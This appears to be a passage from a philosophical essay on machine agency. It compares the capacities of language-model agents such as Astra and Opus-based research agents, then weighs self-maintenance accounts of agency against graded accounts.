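| Decision-making | Astra used fewer actions than the typical person on 96 per cent of levels | The research agents gave up good hypotheses after weak tests |
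| Planning and self-monitoring | Agents planned long sequences of moves and drew up research schedules | The research agents abandoned their schedules and misjudged the time they had |
| Learning | Astra learned the rules of new games while playing | What it learned stayed in its record, not in the model; the research agents used criticism poorly |
| Autonomy | The research agents ran experiments for days without technical advice | People set the task, fixed a software fault, extended the deadline and asked for clearer writing |

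This evidence comes from more than one system. Astra did well on short, closed games, and agents built on Opus 4.8 did badly on long, open problems, so these studies don't show how Astra would do as a researcher. In several rows, the model and the task both change, so their effects can't be separated.

The second capacity is also incomplete because, as Chai and Railton note, people still specify most of these agents' final goals, and the agents choose only the steps towards them. An agent's ability to infer what wins a game is impressive, but its designers set winning as the goal. This fits Cotton-Barratt and Douglas's picture of goals in one system and planning in another.

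The profile fits Tomasello's sequence badly. These agents write down causal rules, which he associates with great apes, but are poor at seeing and moving, which lizards do well. The sequence may still be right as a history of animal agency, but it looks doubtful as a condition on agency in machines, unless one denies that software that only reads and writes text can act at all. But the profile doesn't show that agents can do without the basic capacities. These agents have some representation and some goals, and they perform worse where their perception is poor.

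### Agents that do not maintain themselves

Some philosophers think that a profile of this kind misses what makes something an agent. Barandiaran and Almendros set three conditions:

- **Individuality:** the system produces or sustains itself and so separates itself from its surroundings.
- **Normativity:** keeping itself going gives it standards of its own, by which things can go well or badly for it.
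- **Interactional asymmetry:** the system is the source of its dealings with its surroundings, which it adjusts according to those standards.

"Transforming Agency" requires an autonomous agent to maintain itself, have its own standards and be the source of its own actions. A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. Its metabolism builds the membrane that separates it from the water. Because it has to keep doing so, sugar is good for it and poison is bad, whether or not anyone says so, and it swims accordingly. A language model fails the first condition because people build it and keep it running, and nothing it writes helps to keep it in existence. It fails the second because its standards come from a training process that people designed. On the third, the paper accepts that memory, planning and tools can make a model less purely reactive, but it still concludes that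 the model is an automaton, a "library-that-talks", and not an autonomous agent.

This is a claim about what agency is, so better performance alone can't refute it. Even if Astra ran a prize-winning laboratory for ten years, Barandiaran and Almendros could still say that nothing was at stake for it.

Some of their supporting evidence is out of date, though this doesn't affect the claim about self-maintenance. They say a model never realises its mistakes unless someone prompts it to. But in one of the runs that Kirgis and colleagues describe, a new result seemed to overturn the agent's main finding, and the agent checked the statistics and found an error. They also say ChatGPT has no internal state, which is true of a bare model between calls but not of an agent whose harness preserves its reasoning.

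The usual reply is that agency comes in degrees and kinds. Dung counts a system as minimally goal-directed if it seeks out and maintains certain states across many situations, so that we can predict it better by treating it as having goals. A chess program meets this standard, but a pocket calculator doesn't. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) similarly doesn't require agents to have mental states like ours. On such accounts, a bacterium and a research agent each have aspects of agency that the other lacks, though the research agent has many more of them.

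That reply is enough for agency as a general capacity. Bacteria maintain themselves but can't carry out a long project. A system's planning and self-monitoring are much better evidence of whether it can carry one out than its ability to repair its own hardware. Self-maintenance matters more to whether an agent's goals are in any sense its own. A single list of the parts of agency can hide the difference between these two questions, because "goal-directedness" may mean either pursuing a goal or having a goal of one's own.

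An account of degrees of agency needs more than the usefulness of attributing goals to a system. By that test alone, the body that Peacocke imagined, run from Mars by an enormous list of typical human behaviour, would be as much an agent as a person. Dung avoids this by asking for more at the upper end of the scale. A system is highly goal-directed only if it represents the value of different outcomes separately from what each action leads to, and uses both to choose. Specific capacities therefore still matter, since a system can't reach the upper end by behaviour alone. Whether a language-model agent reaches it depends on its internal workings, which can't be inferred from a high score on ARC-AGI-3.
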